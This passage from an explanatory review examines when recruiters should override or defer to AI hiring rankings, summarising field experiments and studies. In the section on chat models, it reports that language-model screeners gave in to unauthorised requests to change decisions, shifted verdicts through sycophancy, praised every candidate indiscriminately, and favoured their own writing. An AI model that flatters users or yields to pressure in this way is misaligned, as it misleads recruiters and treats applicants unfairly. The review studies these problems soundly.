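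The 80-day figure is the one the employer can't observe, and more data about hired workers wouldn't reveal it. The most reliable solution would be to hire at random some of the applicants the manager and the test disagree about, but few employers would be willing to do that.

Some applicants whom a manager passed over in one month got a job at the same location in a later one, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare how long they and the applicants chosen ahead of them stayed. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The gap was clearer when the manager had chosen a red applicant. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

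This is the most direct evidence in the paper that individual exceptions were wrong, at least when managers chose the lowest-rated applicants. It doesn't cover everyone they turned away, because applicants who were hired later may have been better than those who were never hired. Delay itself might also have mattered, for example if the strongest applicants were still busy elsewhere when the first jobs came up, but Hoffman and colleagues found no link between delays and worker quality.

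### Recruiters and software score the same interviews

Another way around the problem is to follow applicants to whatever job they get. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment led from Monash University in Australia. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned most of the applicants to record answers to five interview questions without an interviewer present. Only 40% of these applicants completed the interview, while 85% of a comparison group clicked a link to confirm their interest, which was all they had to do. Strong applicants also dropped out in large numbers, so software that saves recruiters time can lose an employer good candidates before anyone has ranked them.

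Of the completed interviews, 1,019 received scores from both a commercial AI tool and a professional recruiter. The tool, part of an interview platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time, analyses only the transcript. Four recruiters from an international firm watched or listened to the recordings and scored them using the same criteria. They didn't know that software was scoring the interviews too.

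A year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. For each outcome, the table shows the percentage-point change in an applicant's chances associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| A year after applying | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| Had found work (applicants who had been unemployed) | +7.9 | +1.2 |
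| Had a senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The recruiters' figures for finding work and seniority are too close to zero to mean anything. Their scores did somewhat predict whether an applicant would get a new job when used alone. But when Avery and colleagues put both scores into one model, the AI's figure hardly changed, at 6.8 points, while the recruiters' fell to 0.9. Someone who already had the AI's score would have learned almost nothing more about an applicant's prospects from the recruiter's.

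The AI was still a weak predictor. Its score accounted for about 2% of the variation in who got a new job, and its lead over the recruiters on that outcome was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence for a lead is stronger for seniority, but the researchers hadn't listed that outcome in advance.

Avery and colleagues measured applicants' success in the labour market, not how well they would have done the advertised jobs. Because so many large companies use the same platform, some applicants may have found work partly because another employer's software also scored their answers highly. That would make the AI's score look like a more accurate measure of ability than it was. The recruiters were also scoring recordings for a fixed wage. They couldn't call an applicant's former colleague or talk to the hiring manager, which is how recruiters often get their private information.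 They also never saw the AI's score, so they could not have overridden it.

The recruiters' weaknesses resemble those in the older research on holistic judgment. Their scores drifted upwards over the working day, and the later scores were less predictive. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which made it hard to tell applicants apart. Their scores for the first answer had correlations above 0.80 with their scores for the other four, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Avery and colleagues interpret this as a first impression influencing the later scores, though some applicants may simply have answered all five questions well or badly.

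The developer had trained the AI on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts. The AI may therefore be another formula that learned from experts and then outperformed them by being consistent. If so, human judgment contributed usefully through the training data, where averaging over many raters removes much of the noise.

The two methods also produced different shortlists. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top tenth of applicants and 42% of the AI's. Underrepresented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, made up 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. Avery and colleagues conclude that AI can make shortlists more diverse. Whether it made them fairer depends on how fairness is judged. Of the people who completed the interview, 59% were men and 32% belonged to those minorities, so the recruiters' shortlist was closer to the makeup of the pool. An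 employer who thinks the AI's scores are more accurate could still defend the AI's shortlist on merit.

### Where recruiters improved on the system

Evidence that human judgment makes decisions more accurate comes mainly from complex work outside hiring. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which scientists reviewing grant proposals picked up information about quality that wasn't in the applicants' CVs or other measurable facts. They also cite a study of a highly skilled service profession in which managers' discretion over performance management proved valuable. Both findings fit the idea that experts add more when quality is hard to measure.

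*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a large study at Denmark's biggest job portal, Jobindex, found that recruiters improved on the gender fairness of a system's candidate lists. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can go through before searching or skip.

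Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Their measure compares women's chance of being contacted with men's:

fairness ratio = share of available women contacted ÷ share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters contacted 10 in every 1,000 men with a CV online and 8 in every 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.8.

The average ratio would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's highest-ranked candidates. It was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the recommendations and searched by themselves, and 0.854 when they looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people. The recruiters achieved this without seeing candidates' names, photos or gender, which Jobindex hides from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned old biases from a time when recruiters could see names and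 photos.

This may be complementarity, since the combination beat both the recruiters and the software, but the comparison with the recruiters is less secure. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to the vacancy's difficulty or industry, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 could reflect different kinds of jobs. The comparison with the software is more secure because it can be made within the same vacancies. Where recruiters consulted the recommendations, the software's top candidates alone had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.854 for the people the recruiters contacted.

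Much of the improvement came from searching beyond the software's list. Candidates the recruiters chose from the recommendations had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.876 for those they found afterwards. Kaya and Bogers think seeing the recommendations may have influenced the later searches, but they couldn't observe how. A recruiter who only approves or rejects names on a list would be unable to correct it by searching for other candidates.

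The ratio doesn't account for who was qualified for a particular job. It compares the candidates contacted with everyone whose CV was online, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could push it below 1 even if recruiters treated men and women alike. In work with iron and metal, for example, the ratio was 0.49 even among CVs in that field, while for medical secretaries it was 2.43. The ratio is more useful for comparing recruiters with software on the same vacancies than for deciding whether either was fair.

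It also can't show that the recruiters chose better workers, because Jobindex doesn't find out whom its clients hire or how those people perform. Lists with a higher fairness ratio drew no fewer positive replies from candidates, which is some evidence that recruiters weren't contacting women who had no interest in the jobs.

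## Why do HR professionals override rankings, and which reasons hold up?

Jobindex's recruiters improved on the software's list partly by searching beyond it, which was a normal part of their job. In most hiring systems, a recruiter who wants someone from further down the list has to override the ranking, and usually has a reason. That reason should be examined, because the exceptions that Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied shortened tenure on balance.

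Some reasons for overriding a ranking concern the candidate, the job or the ranking itself, and a colleague could check them. Others concern the recruiter, who may still be annoyed by the software's last mistake or may want to make the decision alone. A recruiter with such a motive could still be right about Ruth, the payroll manager ranked 140th, but the motive doesn't make that more likely.

### What the recruiter knows and the software doesn't

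Private information is the easiest reason to defend. In 15 interviews that Li and colleagues conducted between June and September 2020, several recruiters described knowledge their software didn't take into account. One technical recruiter worked outside the main technology hubs, where few people matched a job description exactly. This recruiter had learned to look for transferable skills and worried that the software would overlook people who had them. Another said a search for senior software developers might return only people with at least five years' experience and miss many qualified people with less.

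Both recruiters had a plausible point. How much experience to ask for depends partly on how many suitable people are available, and comparing a CV with a job description doesn't show that. But the first recruiter's evidence against the software was weak. This recruiter entered few search terms to avoid excluding anyone, and the top results were too general to be useful. Li and colleagues report that these poor matches strengthened the recruiter's belief in searching by hand. The software may have been bad at the task, but the poor matches could also have come from the lack of search terms.

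Recruiters can also cause the fault they object to. A senior sourcer, whose job is to find candidates, clicked "like" on several people from Google, and the software then recommended only people from Google. It made sense to reject that list, but the sourcer's own clicks had produced it. The technical recruiter avoided rating suggestions for fear of changing what colleagues on the same account saw, so the software never received feedback that might have improved its matches.

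The same sourcer also described bypassing an automated assessment that the company required candidates to complete. Many of the best candidates didn't want to take it, so the sourcer began skipping it and asking the questions in person, which took much longer. One candidate who skipped the assessment turned out to be the best hire the sourcer had made. That candidate had no score, so the sourcer wasn't overriding a ranking. The sourcer did have a good reason to question the procedure, since a test can't rank people who refuse to take it, and the company could have counted the refusals. The excellent hire is weaker evidence, because the sourcer didn't say how the others who skipped the assessment turned out.

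### When the job changes after the ranking

A ranking can also be out of date, because the employer's requirements may have changed since the software produced it. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop with 30 people, including recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers. The specialists said that recruiters often go back to the business to clarify or change the job specification, and that they refine their criteria as they talk to candidates.

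This is a good reason to distrust the whole list, but not to move only one person up it. If the hospitals now want someone who has replaced a payroll system, that requirement applies to all 200 applicants. A recruiter who considers it only for Ruth gives her an advantage over anyone else with the same experience. Where possible, the recruiter should correct the job description and run the ranking again. The new ranking won't pick up experience that CVs leave out, as Ruth's does, so the recruiter may also have to ask other plausible candidates about it.

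Specialists at the workshop also talked about "reading between the lines" of a CV. For example, a focus on measurable results might indicate structured thinking, which automated software would probably miss. Nobody at the workshop tested this inference against candidates' later performance. It is probably also less reliable now that applicants can ask a language model to add such phrasing.

The software's gaps depend partly on who helped to build it. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed the development of a hiring algorithm at a large international organisation for two years. The developers initially wanted to keep HR experts out, so that the system would learn from data without inheriting the experts' assumptions. They ended up alternating between excluding expert knowledge and bringing it back in. Working closely with the technology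 also made both groups think harder about how they reached their own conclusions, and they settled on a practice that combined machine learning with expertise.

If recruiters keep overriding a ranking for the same reason, the employer may be able to build that reason into the system. Suppose they repeatedly override it to keep candidates who have worked in hospitals under another job title. A developer could add those titles to the model and test whether its predictions improve. Recruiters would then have one less reason to intervene. The study, an ethnography of one organisation, explains how expertise was brought back into the system, but it doesn't establish that the combined approach led to better hires.

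### How precise is rank 140?

Even when the recruiter has no extra information, the ranking may be too unstable to justify treating two candidates differently. Nair and colleagues developed a measure of this instability based on Humble AI, an approach in which designers take a model's limitations seriously. They tried the measure on a widely used hiring platform, with real job specifications and anonymised candidate profiles.

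Instead of relying on a single score per candidate, Nair and colleagues create many altered copies of each profile, hiding some of its features at random, and have the software score every copy. Each candidate then has a range of scores. The next step is to draw one score at random from every candidate's range, put the candidates in order, and repeat this many times. The result is a set of probabilities:

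*p*ᵢⱼ = share of draws in which candidate *i* takes place *j*

A candidate's rank set lists the places they could plausibly take and the probability of each. In an invented example, Ruth might come between 30th and 80th in a quarter of the draws, between 81st and 150th in half, and lower in the rest. Her expected rank is her average place over all the draws. Nair and colleagues also calculate the entropy of each rank set, which is zero if a candidate always takes the same place and rises as the possible places become more spread out. They suggest that candidates with high entropy may need a manual review.

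They then compared the platform's usual ranking with one that used expected ranks, assuming a pool of 1,000 candidates and a recruiter who sees the top 50. They used two measures of similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Rank-biased overlap also accounts for order and gives most weight to the top of the list. Both are 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nobody in common.

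For a ReactJS developer (a kind of web programmer), the Jaccard similarity was 0.136 and the rank-biased overlap was 0.224. Each list had 50 names, so a similarity of 0.136 means that only 12 people appeared on both. For a pharmaceutical warehouse associate, the figures were 0.695 and 0.714, and the lists shared 41 people. None of the other 15 listings had a Jaccard similarity above 0.32. A payroll job similar to the one Ruth applied for had 0.25, or 20 people in common.

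The agreement figures measure how strongly a rank depends on particular features of the profile, not how often the rank is wrong. A developer's score should fall if the software hides their programming experience, so low agreement doesn't mean the usual list was wrong. Nair and colleagues could test accuracy only on synthetic data, where they knew the true order and added random noise to the scores. Expected ranks came closer to the true order than single scores did. Averaging reduces random noise, but it wouldn't correct a model that undervalues career breaks in every copy of Ruth's profile.

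### Ten identical CVs

A simpler test is to submit the same CV more than once. The campaign group Privacy International did this on two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026, and published the results in *Humanless Resources?* that July. The group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One staff member applied to all the legal jobs with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist jobs.

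Talenteria scored the legal CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was steadier and gave the technologist a 28% match in eight of the ten applications. But when the technologist applied with a CV written by ChatGPT, Manatal's scores for identical applications included both 55% and 78%.

Differences of this size matter most near a cut-off. If an employer rejected everyone with a score below 6, the same legal officer would pass on some attempts and fail on others. Privacy International later set such a threshold on Talenteria, and the software also applied it inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score. A recruiter who noticed this would have good grounds to set the result aside, whatever they thought of the candidate.

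The platforms also made mistakes that a specialist could have spotted. One screening question asked which programming languages the technologist knew, and the expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The technologist listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and received one star out of four and a "No match", partly for not mentioning Java or C#. Privacy International argues that a technical recruiter would have known how easily skills in one language carry over to another. If a recruiter overrode the software for that reason, the hiring manager could confirm the claim about programming.

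Privacy International used free trials, two real people's careers and a small number of applications, so the results don't show how often such problems occur. Talenteria (2026) replies that it has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5 and now derives more specific criteria from each job description. It also says that knockout questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work, and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Privacy International agrees that people vary, but responds that they can at least explain their decisions.

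Talenteria's point about human reviewers also applies to recruiters who replace an unstable score with a first impression. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, recruiters' scores drifted upwards during the day, so a recruiter, like the software, might score Ruth inconsistently. And if her rank of 140 is unreliable, so are the ranks of the people around her. An unstable ranking therefore justifies reading more CVs near the cut-off, or having two people score them separately, but it doesn't by itself justify choosing Ruth.

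More recent results suggest that the instability varies between systems. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine language models scored each set of application materials four times on a scale of 1 to 10. The spread between repeated scores (standard deviation) averaged no more than half a point for any model. The models also agreed closely about which candidates were stronger, but the test deliberately included a stronger and a weaker group for each job. A half-point spread would rarely confuse the two groups, but it could easily reorder candidates within one of them.

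### Models that prefer their own writing

A recruiter might also object that the ranking rewards applicants for using the right chatbot. Both platforms in Privacy International's tests scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than those the staff members had written themselves, even though one of the ChatGPT versions had a placeholder where the applicant's degree should have been.

The test doesn't show why the system favoured AI-written CVs. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the staff members pasted the entire job listing into ChatGPT when asking for a CV, so the CV repeated the listing's wording. Talenteria gives much the same explanation and says its system doesn't intentionally favour AI-written CVs. A system that rewards copied keywords is still a problem for recruiters, but a different one from a system that recognises and favours its own style.

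Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for a preference of the second sort. They used 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for each CV, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the CV or a job description.

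After adjusting for measurable differences in writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models chose their own summaries over human-written ones by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's margin of 82 points means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. The adjustment may have missed some differences in quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge a sample of the summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even where the human judges preferred the human-written ones.

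The preference shrank when a model only polished an existing summary, which is probably closer to how many applicants use these tools. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82% to about 49%. Results were mixed when models compared their own text with another model's. Some models had no consistent preference, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Pagan and colleagues used newer models and a more realistic task. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications. When the scoring models saw the CV as well as the letter, they favored their own letters by at most 0.22 points on the ten-point scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference. In the worst combination of writing and scoring models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model wrote the letter.

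These results suggest that the problem is fairly small when the scoring model can see the full CV. Pagan and colleagues compared only letters written by different models, so their results don't contradict Xu and colleagues' finding about human writing. Someone like Ruth, who may have written her own CV, could still be at a disadvantage.

Ruth's recruiter can test whether the style of her CV lowered her ranking by putting her facts and those of a few higher-ranked applicants into the same plain format and having the software score them all again. Chen and Xiao found that AI-polished prose and layout damage were among the changes that unsettled results the most, so removing both is a sensible start. If Ruth rises well above the others, her CV's style was probably holding her back. If her position doesn't change, the recruiter needs another reason to override the ranking.

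### Telling a chat model that it is wrong

If a recruiter using a chat model objects to Ruth's rating, the model may well give her a higher one. It is unclear whether this should count as a second opinion in her favour, because there appears to be no hiring study in which researchers checked whether a model's ratings became more accurate after recruiters made reasoned objections to them.

The closest evidence from hiring concerns users who tell a model to change its decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that language models screening CVs complied with about 65% of such requests from users who had no authority to make them. Explicit permission rules could reduce that to 1%. The users asked for exceptions without presenting evidence that the model had made a mistake.

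Research outside hiring suggests that continued argument can also change a model's verdict. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) covers conversations with 13 models on matters of opinion. When the user argued directly for a view, the share of the models' verdicts that matched it rose from 22% to 71% during the conversation. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Because opinion questions have no agreed answer, the result can't show whether the models moved towards the truth or away from it.

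*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses factual questions to check whether a model's answer is correct before and after a user pushes back. A change from right to wrong counts as regressive sycophancy, and a change from wrong to right as progressive. Researchers could make the same distinction for a CV rating only if they knew how good the candidate really was.

Some models may be so generous that their praise means little. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine language models acted as an HR manager and assessed completed questionnaires. None rejected any candidate, and two, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat, strongly recommended every one.

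When a recruiter objects to a rating and the model changes it, the change is evidence that the recruiter was right only if the model changes wrong ratings more often than right ones. Suppose recruiters object to 100 ratings and are right about 40 of them. If the model changes 70% of the ratings regardless, it changes 28 that were wrong and 42 that were right. Recruiters were right about 40% of the changed ratings, the same share as for all their objections. If the model instead changed 90% of the wrong ratings and 60% of the right ones, it would change 36 of each, and a change would raise the chance that the recruiter was right from 40% to 50%. Nobody knows which case is closer to real hiring.

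If a recruiter tells the model that Ruth once led a payroll replacement, rather than just that she deserves a better rating, this adds a relevant fact and may justify a higher score. But the model can't verify the fact, and the recruiter is relying on Ruth's own account.

The recruiter can at least avoid influencing the answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes measuring sycophancy by having a model judge a person's opinion or behaviour as if it were someone else's, then respond to the same text as a message from that person, and comparing the two responses. A recruiter could borrow the first step by opening a new conversation, adding the payroll project to Ruth's file and asking for a rating without mentioning the earlier one or hinting at a preference. The new rating would be less influenced by the recruiter, though the model would still have the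 same weaknesses.

### Losing faith after one mistake

Recruiters may also override a ranking because they have seen the software rank a candidate wrongly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*, using university and online participants who were not HR professionals. In several of their five experiments, participants used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students would do. In the others, they forecast numbers of airline passengers.

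In one study, participants chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Beforehand, some saw the model make forecasts and learned how accurate they were, while others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster, because they lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

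In hiring, recruiters are also more likely to notice the software's mistakes than their own. They can see within minutes that a person at the top of the list is unsuitable, but they hear nothing more about the good applicants they turned down. After a few months, even a recruiter with a perfect memory could know of many mistakes by the software and hardly any of their own.

However, distrust counts as algorithm aversion only if people trust the algorithm less than they should. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey could establish this because they knew how the students had done. An employer that has never checked its ranking against later performance can't fairly accuse its recruiters of aversion. A recruiter who saw Talenteria score the same CV 5.5 and 7.23 would have been sensible to stop trusting its scores.

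The type of mistake also matters. If the software misread the dates in a two-column CV, it will probably misread others like it, so the recruiter should check every applicant who used that layout, including the ones who don't appeal to them. But if it read everything correctly and ranked someone highly who then left after a month, that may just be the ordinary error of a model that is right most of the time. A recruiter who is less accurate than the model and starts overriding it at every disagreement will make the decisions less accurate.

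### Trusting one's instincts

Other recruiters distrust rankings because they believe they can judge people better themselves. In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, Highhouse (2008) traces this to the beliefs that someone with enough skill can predict almost perfectly how an applicant will perform, and that people get better at such predictions with experience.

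Any formula looks bad to someone who believes that near-perfect prediction is possible. A test's published validity makes it clear that the test will be wrong about many people. Nobody has calculated the error rate of a manager's intuition, so the manager can imagine that it is much lower, despite the findings of Kuncel and colleagues. Highhouse argues that much of what determines success in a job can't be predicted by any method before someone starts it.

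Trusting experience is reasonable in jobs where people quickly find out whether they were right. Recruiters often don't, so twenty years in the job can make them faster and more confident without making their predictions more accurate.

Highhouse draws his argument from earlier research and didn't test it on recruiters using modern software. The interviews by Li and colleagues fit it only partly. The technical recruiter who preferred manual searches said they were very confident in them, and another recruiter said of the sourcing software, "I can do everything that it can do for me", given a little time. These two had five and six years of experience, while the senior sourcer had 22 and valued the software enough to pay for it personally when the company wouldn't. Fifteen interviews can't establish a pattern, but they give reason not to assume that resistance is typical of the most experienced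 recruiters.

A hunch may still be worth following up. If Ruth's recruiter was impressed by the phone call, something Ruth said was probably the reason. It might have been a precise account of how her team ran two payroll systems side by side for three months, or a shared fondness for the same town. The recruiter can write down what it was and ask other candidates about it. If nothing specific comes to mind, the employer cannot tell this hunch from the ones that led to hires who left early in the study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li.

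### Keeping control of the decision

People may also resist a ranking because it leaves them with less to decide. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) call this the autonomy-validity dilemma in mechanical prediction, because the fixed rule that improves predictions also limits the decision-maker's freedom.

Autonomy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. For *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (2023), Neumann, Niessen and colleagues ran two surveys, with 323 participants in total, and two focus groups. The participants made decisions about people as part of their work in HR or psychological practice in several Western countries. Many said they mostly combined information holistically, usually in teams. Their most common reasons for not using a formula were that none was available and that other people involved in the decision wouldn't accept one. Some also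 didn't believe the research on formulas, or thought the best decisions came from combining a formula with holistic judgment.

The worry about acceptance is partly about whether others can see the recruiter's expertise. A hiring manager who asks for advice may feel that a score alone is too little, so the recruiter has an incentive to add something. One HR executive told Li and colleagues that recruiters put up "tremendous resistance" to a screening chatbot whose functions were too similar to their own work. It is unclear from the interview whether the recruiters were protecting their jobs, knew things about screening that the chatbot's designers had missed, or both.

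Autonomy has some value. People who have to defend a decision to a rejected applicant or a disappointed manager can reasonably ask for a real say in it. But that is an argument about how to design the job, and it applies equally to every candidate on the list, so it gives no reason to interview Ruth ahead of the person in 139th place. If recruiters override the ranking now and then mainly to show that they can, they are in effect choosing cases at random, which makes decisions worse when the system is more accurate than they are.

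### Signs of a sound override

In an example from Meehl's 1954 book that psychologists still use, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick to the formula, even if it is excellent on ordinary evenings. The broken leg is a specific fact that clearly affects the outcome, the formula didn't include it, and an X-ray can confirm it.

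Ruth's payroll replacement has most of the same features. The recruiter can say exactly what Ruth did, and the hospitals will soon need someone who has done it. The software couldn't have counted it because her CV mentions only "project work". A colleague could call her former employer to confirm that she led the project. Until someone does, the recruiter is relying on Ruth's own account, which is a good reason to interview her but a weaker reason to hire her.

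Other common reasons each fail in some way. "She would fit in well" isn't specific enough for a second assessor to check. "She went to an excellent university" is easy to verify, but the ranking probably already reflects it, so counting it again would give it too much weight. "She seemed so committed on the phone" may be new information, but two people listening to the same call could easily disagree about it. A mutual friend is a verifiable connection, but it has nothing to do with the work.

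A recruiter who claims the ranking is faulty should have similar evidence, such as a job missing from the extracted text or two different scores for the same CV. Unlike the payroll project, such a fault is only a reason to correct or ignore the score. Ruth still has to compete with everyone else on her merits.

A fact about one applicant can pass every check and still mislead if the recruiter never looked for it in the others. Ruth's recruiter phoned her but not the 139 people ranked above her, some of whom may also have replaced a payroll system and described it just as badly. The recruiter can't call everyone, but a short written question to the 20 applicants already in line for an interview would show whether Ruth's experience is rare. If twelve of them have it too, the recruiter loses the main reason for overriding the ranking.

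## When do HR professionals defer to a ranking they could have corrected?

Ruth's recruiter could guard against a mistaken override by sending other applicants a few written questions. Mistaken deference is harder to catch because accepting the ranking takes no effort and leaves no record.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a system's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. A high rate of deference does not prove automation bias, because deferring to a more accurate system may be the best a recruiter can do. To identify the bias, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the professional could have noticed.

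### Good AI, weaker AI and no AI

The most direct test on HR professionals is in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua reports hiring 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform, all with at least a year's experience of HR recruitment. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability and selecting everyone above a certain level, however many that was. Dell'Acqua paid them their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

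Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested people's numeracy. Recruiters saw a name and buttons that opened sections of the CV, but not the test score. Because he had a score for every applicant, he could mark both acceptances and rejections as right or wrong, which an employer can't do.

He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of about 45. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three saw recommendations on every applicant from a different tool, and the tools were right 100%, about 85% and about 75% of the time. The two imperfect tools came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict the same numeracy scores. The 85% tool was the best of these programs, and the 75% tool combined two middling ones. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was. They also had 12 practice applications,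 eight of them with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly.

The main results come from the other 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. He measured accuracy first as the share of correct decisions, then on a ten-point scale that also used the recruiters' confidence. A very confident yes counted as 10, a hesitant yes as 6, a hesitant no as 5 and a very confident no as 1. Confidence therefore raised a recruiter's score when the decision was right and lowered it when the decision was wrong.

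In the table, the accuracy and time figures for the groups with AI are the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of each tool.

| | Correct decisions | Ten-point measure | Followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | – | 20 |
| 75% AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30 |
| 85% AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 19 |

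Recruiters with AI made 5.9 percentage points more correct decisions on average than those without it, although the perfect tool accounts for much of that gain. The paper is well known for the result that recruiters did slightly better with the 75% tool than with the 85% one. On the ten-point measure, this difference was on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics Dell'Acqua adjusted for). The difference in the share of correct decisions was one percentage point, and a gap that large would appear by chance about half the time if the two tools had the same effect. The weaker AI may have left recruiters with better-placed confidence, but there is little evidence that it led them to interview better people.

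The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, and about 1.5 times as long as those without AI. They didn't open significantly more sections of the CV, so they seem to have spent longer on much the same information.

These figures don't fit the title of the paper very well. Recruiters with the 85% tool worked about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and clicked about as often. Recruiters with the weaker tool worked harder than everyone else. Perhaps knowing that a quarter of the recommendations were wrong made them compare each one with the CV.

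### Too much deference or too little?

Recruiters with the better AI departed from its advice about a quarter of the time. Their share of correct decisions was two percentage points higher than that of recruiters without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Popular accounts have overstated the result. In a passage from *Co-Intelligence* quoted in Collins's blog post *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI followed it blindly and made worse decisions than those with no AI at all.

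Collins also points out that the recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Instead, they were right about 74% of the time. On this reading, they deferred too little, and the employer would have done better to take them off the task. The recruiters with the 75% tool were as accurate as the tool alone.

With the 85%-accurate tool, recruiters overrode 26 of every 100 recommendations and made 74 correct decisions. These reported figures suggest that they corrected about 8 of the tool's mistakes and replaced about 18 of its right answers with wrong ones. However, the same arithmetic implies that recruiters caught nearly all of the 75%-accurate tool's mistakes, which is hard to believe. The overall loss of about ten correct decisions per 100 with the better tool is therefore more certain than the split between good and bad overrides.

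Dell'Acqua reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing the groups with the two imperfect tools. He estimates that when recruiters followed the AI more often because it was the better tool, their scores on the ten-point measure fell. The estimate is only marginally significant, and there is no clear effect on the share of correct decisions. It also relies on the strong assumption that the better tool could change accuracy only by making recruiters follow it more, even though the two tools also give different advice.

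The groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the 75% tool read that it had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that any effect on behaviour came from the wording, because people rarely react differently to 75% and 85%. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. If the wording does matter, an employer could keep the better software and describe its mistakes more plainly.

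Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker tool's benefit mainly to experienced recruiters. It raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among the 72% who said they had considerable HR experience, and by 0.4 points among the rest. The perfect tool raised it by 10.9 points in the experienced group and 16.8 points among the rest. This pattern would appear if experienced recruiters trusted their own judgment more, which helps when the software is wrong and hurts when it is right. But the estimates are so imprecise that the differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

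He also writes that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI. If so, they probably learned during the practice applications, because the AI's benefit did not grow during the main task. It was 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second, when nobody was telling them whether they were right.

### Why a recruiter might stop reading

The experiment grew out of a mathematical model in which people sensibly defer to the AI when reading doesn't seem worth the effort, which happens more often the better the AI is.

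In the model, each applicant is either good or not, and the AI gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good applicants tend to get high scores and the others low ones. A number *a* describes how precise the AI is. When *a* is 1, the scores are pure noise, and as *a* rises, they separate the two kinds of applicant more and more sharply. The recruiter uses the score to work out *P*, the probability that the applicant is good. If half of all applicants are good, that probability is

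*P* = *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

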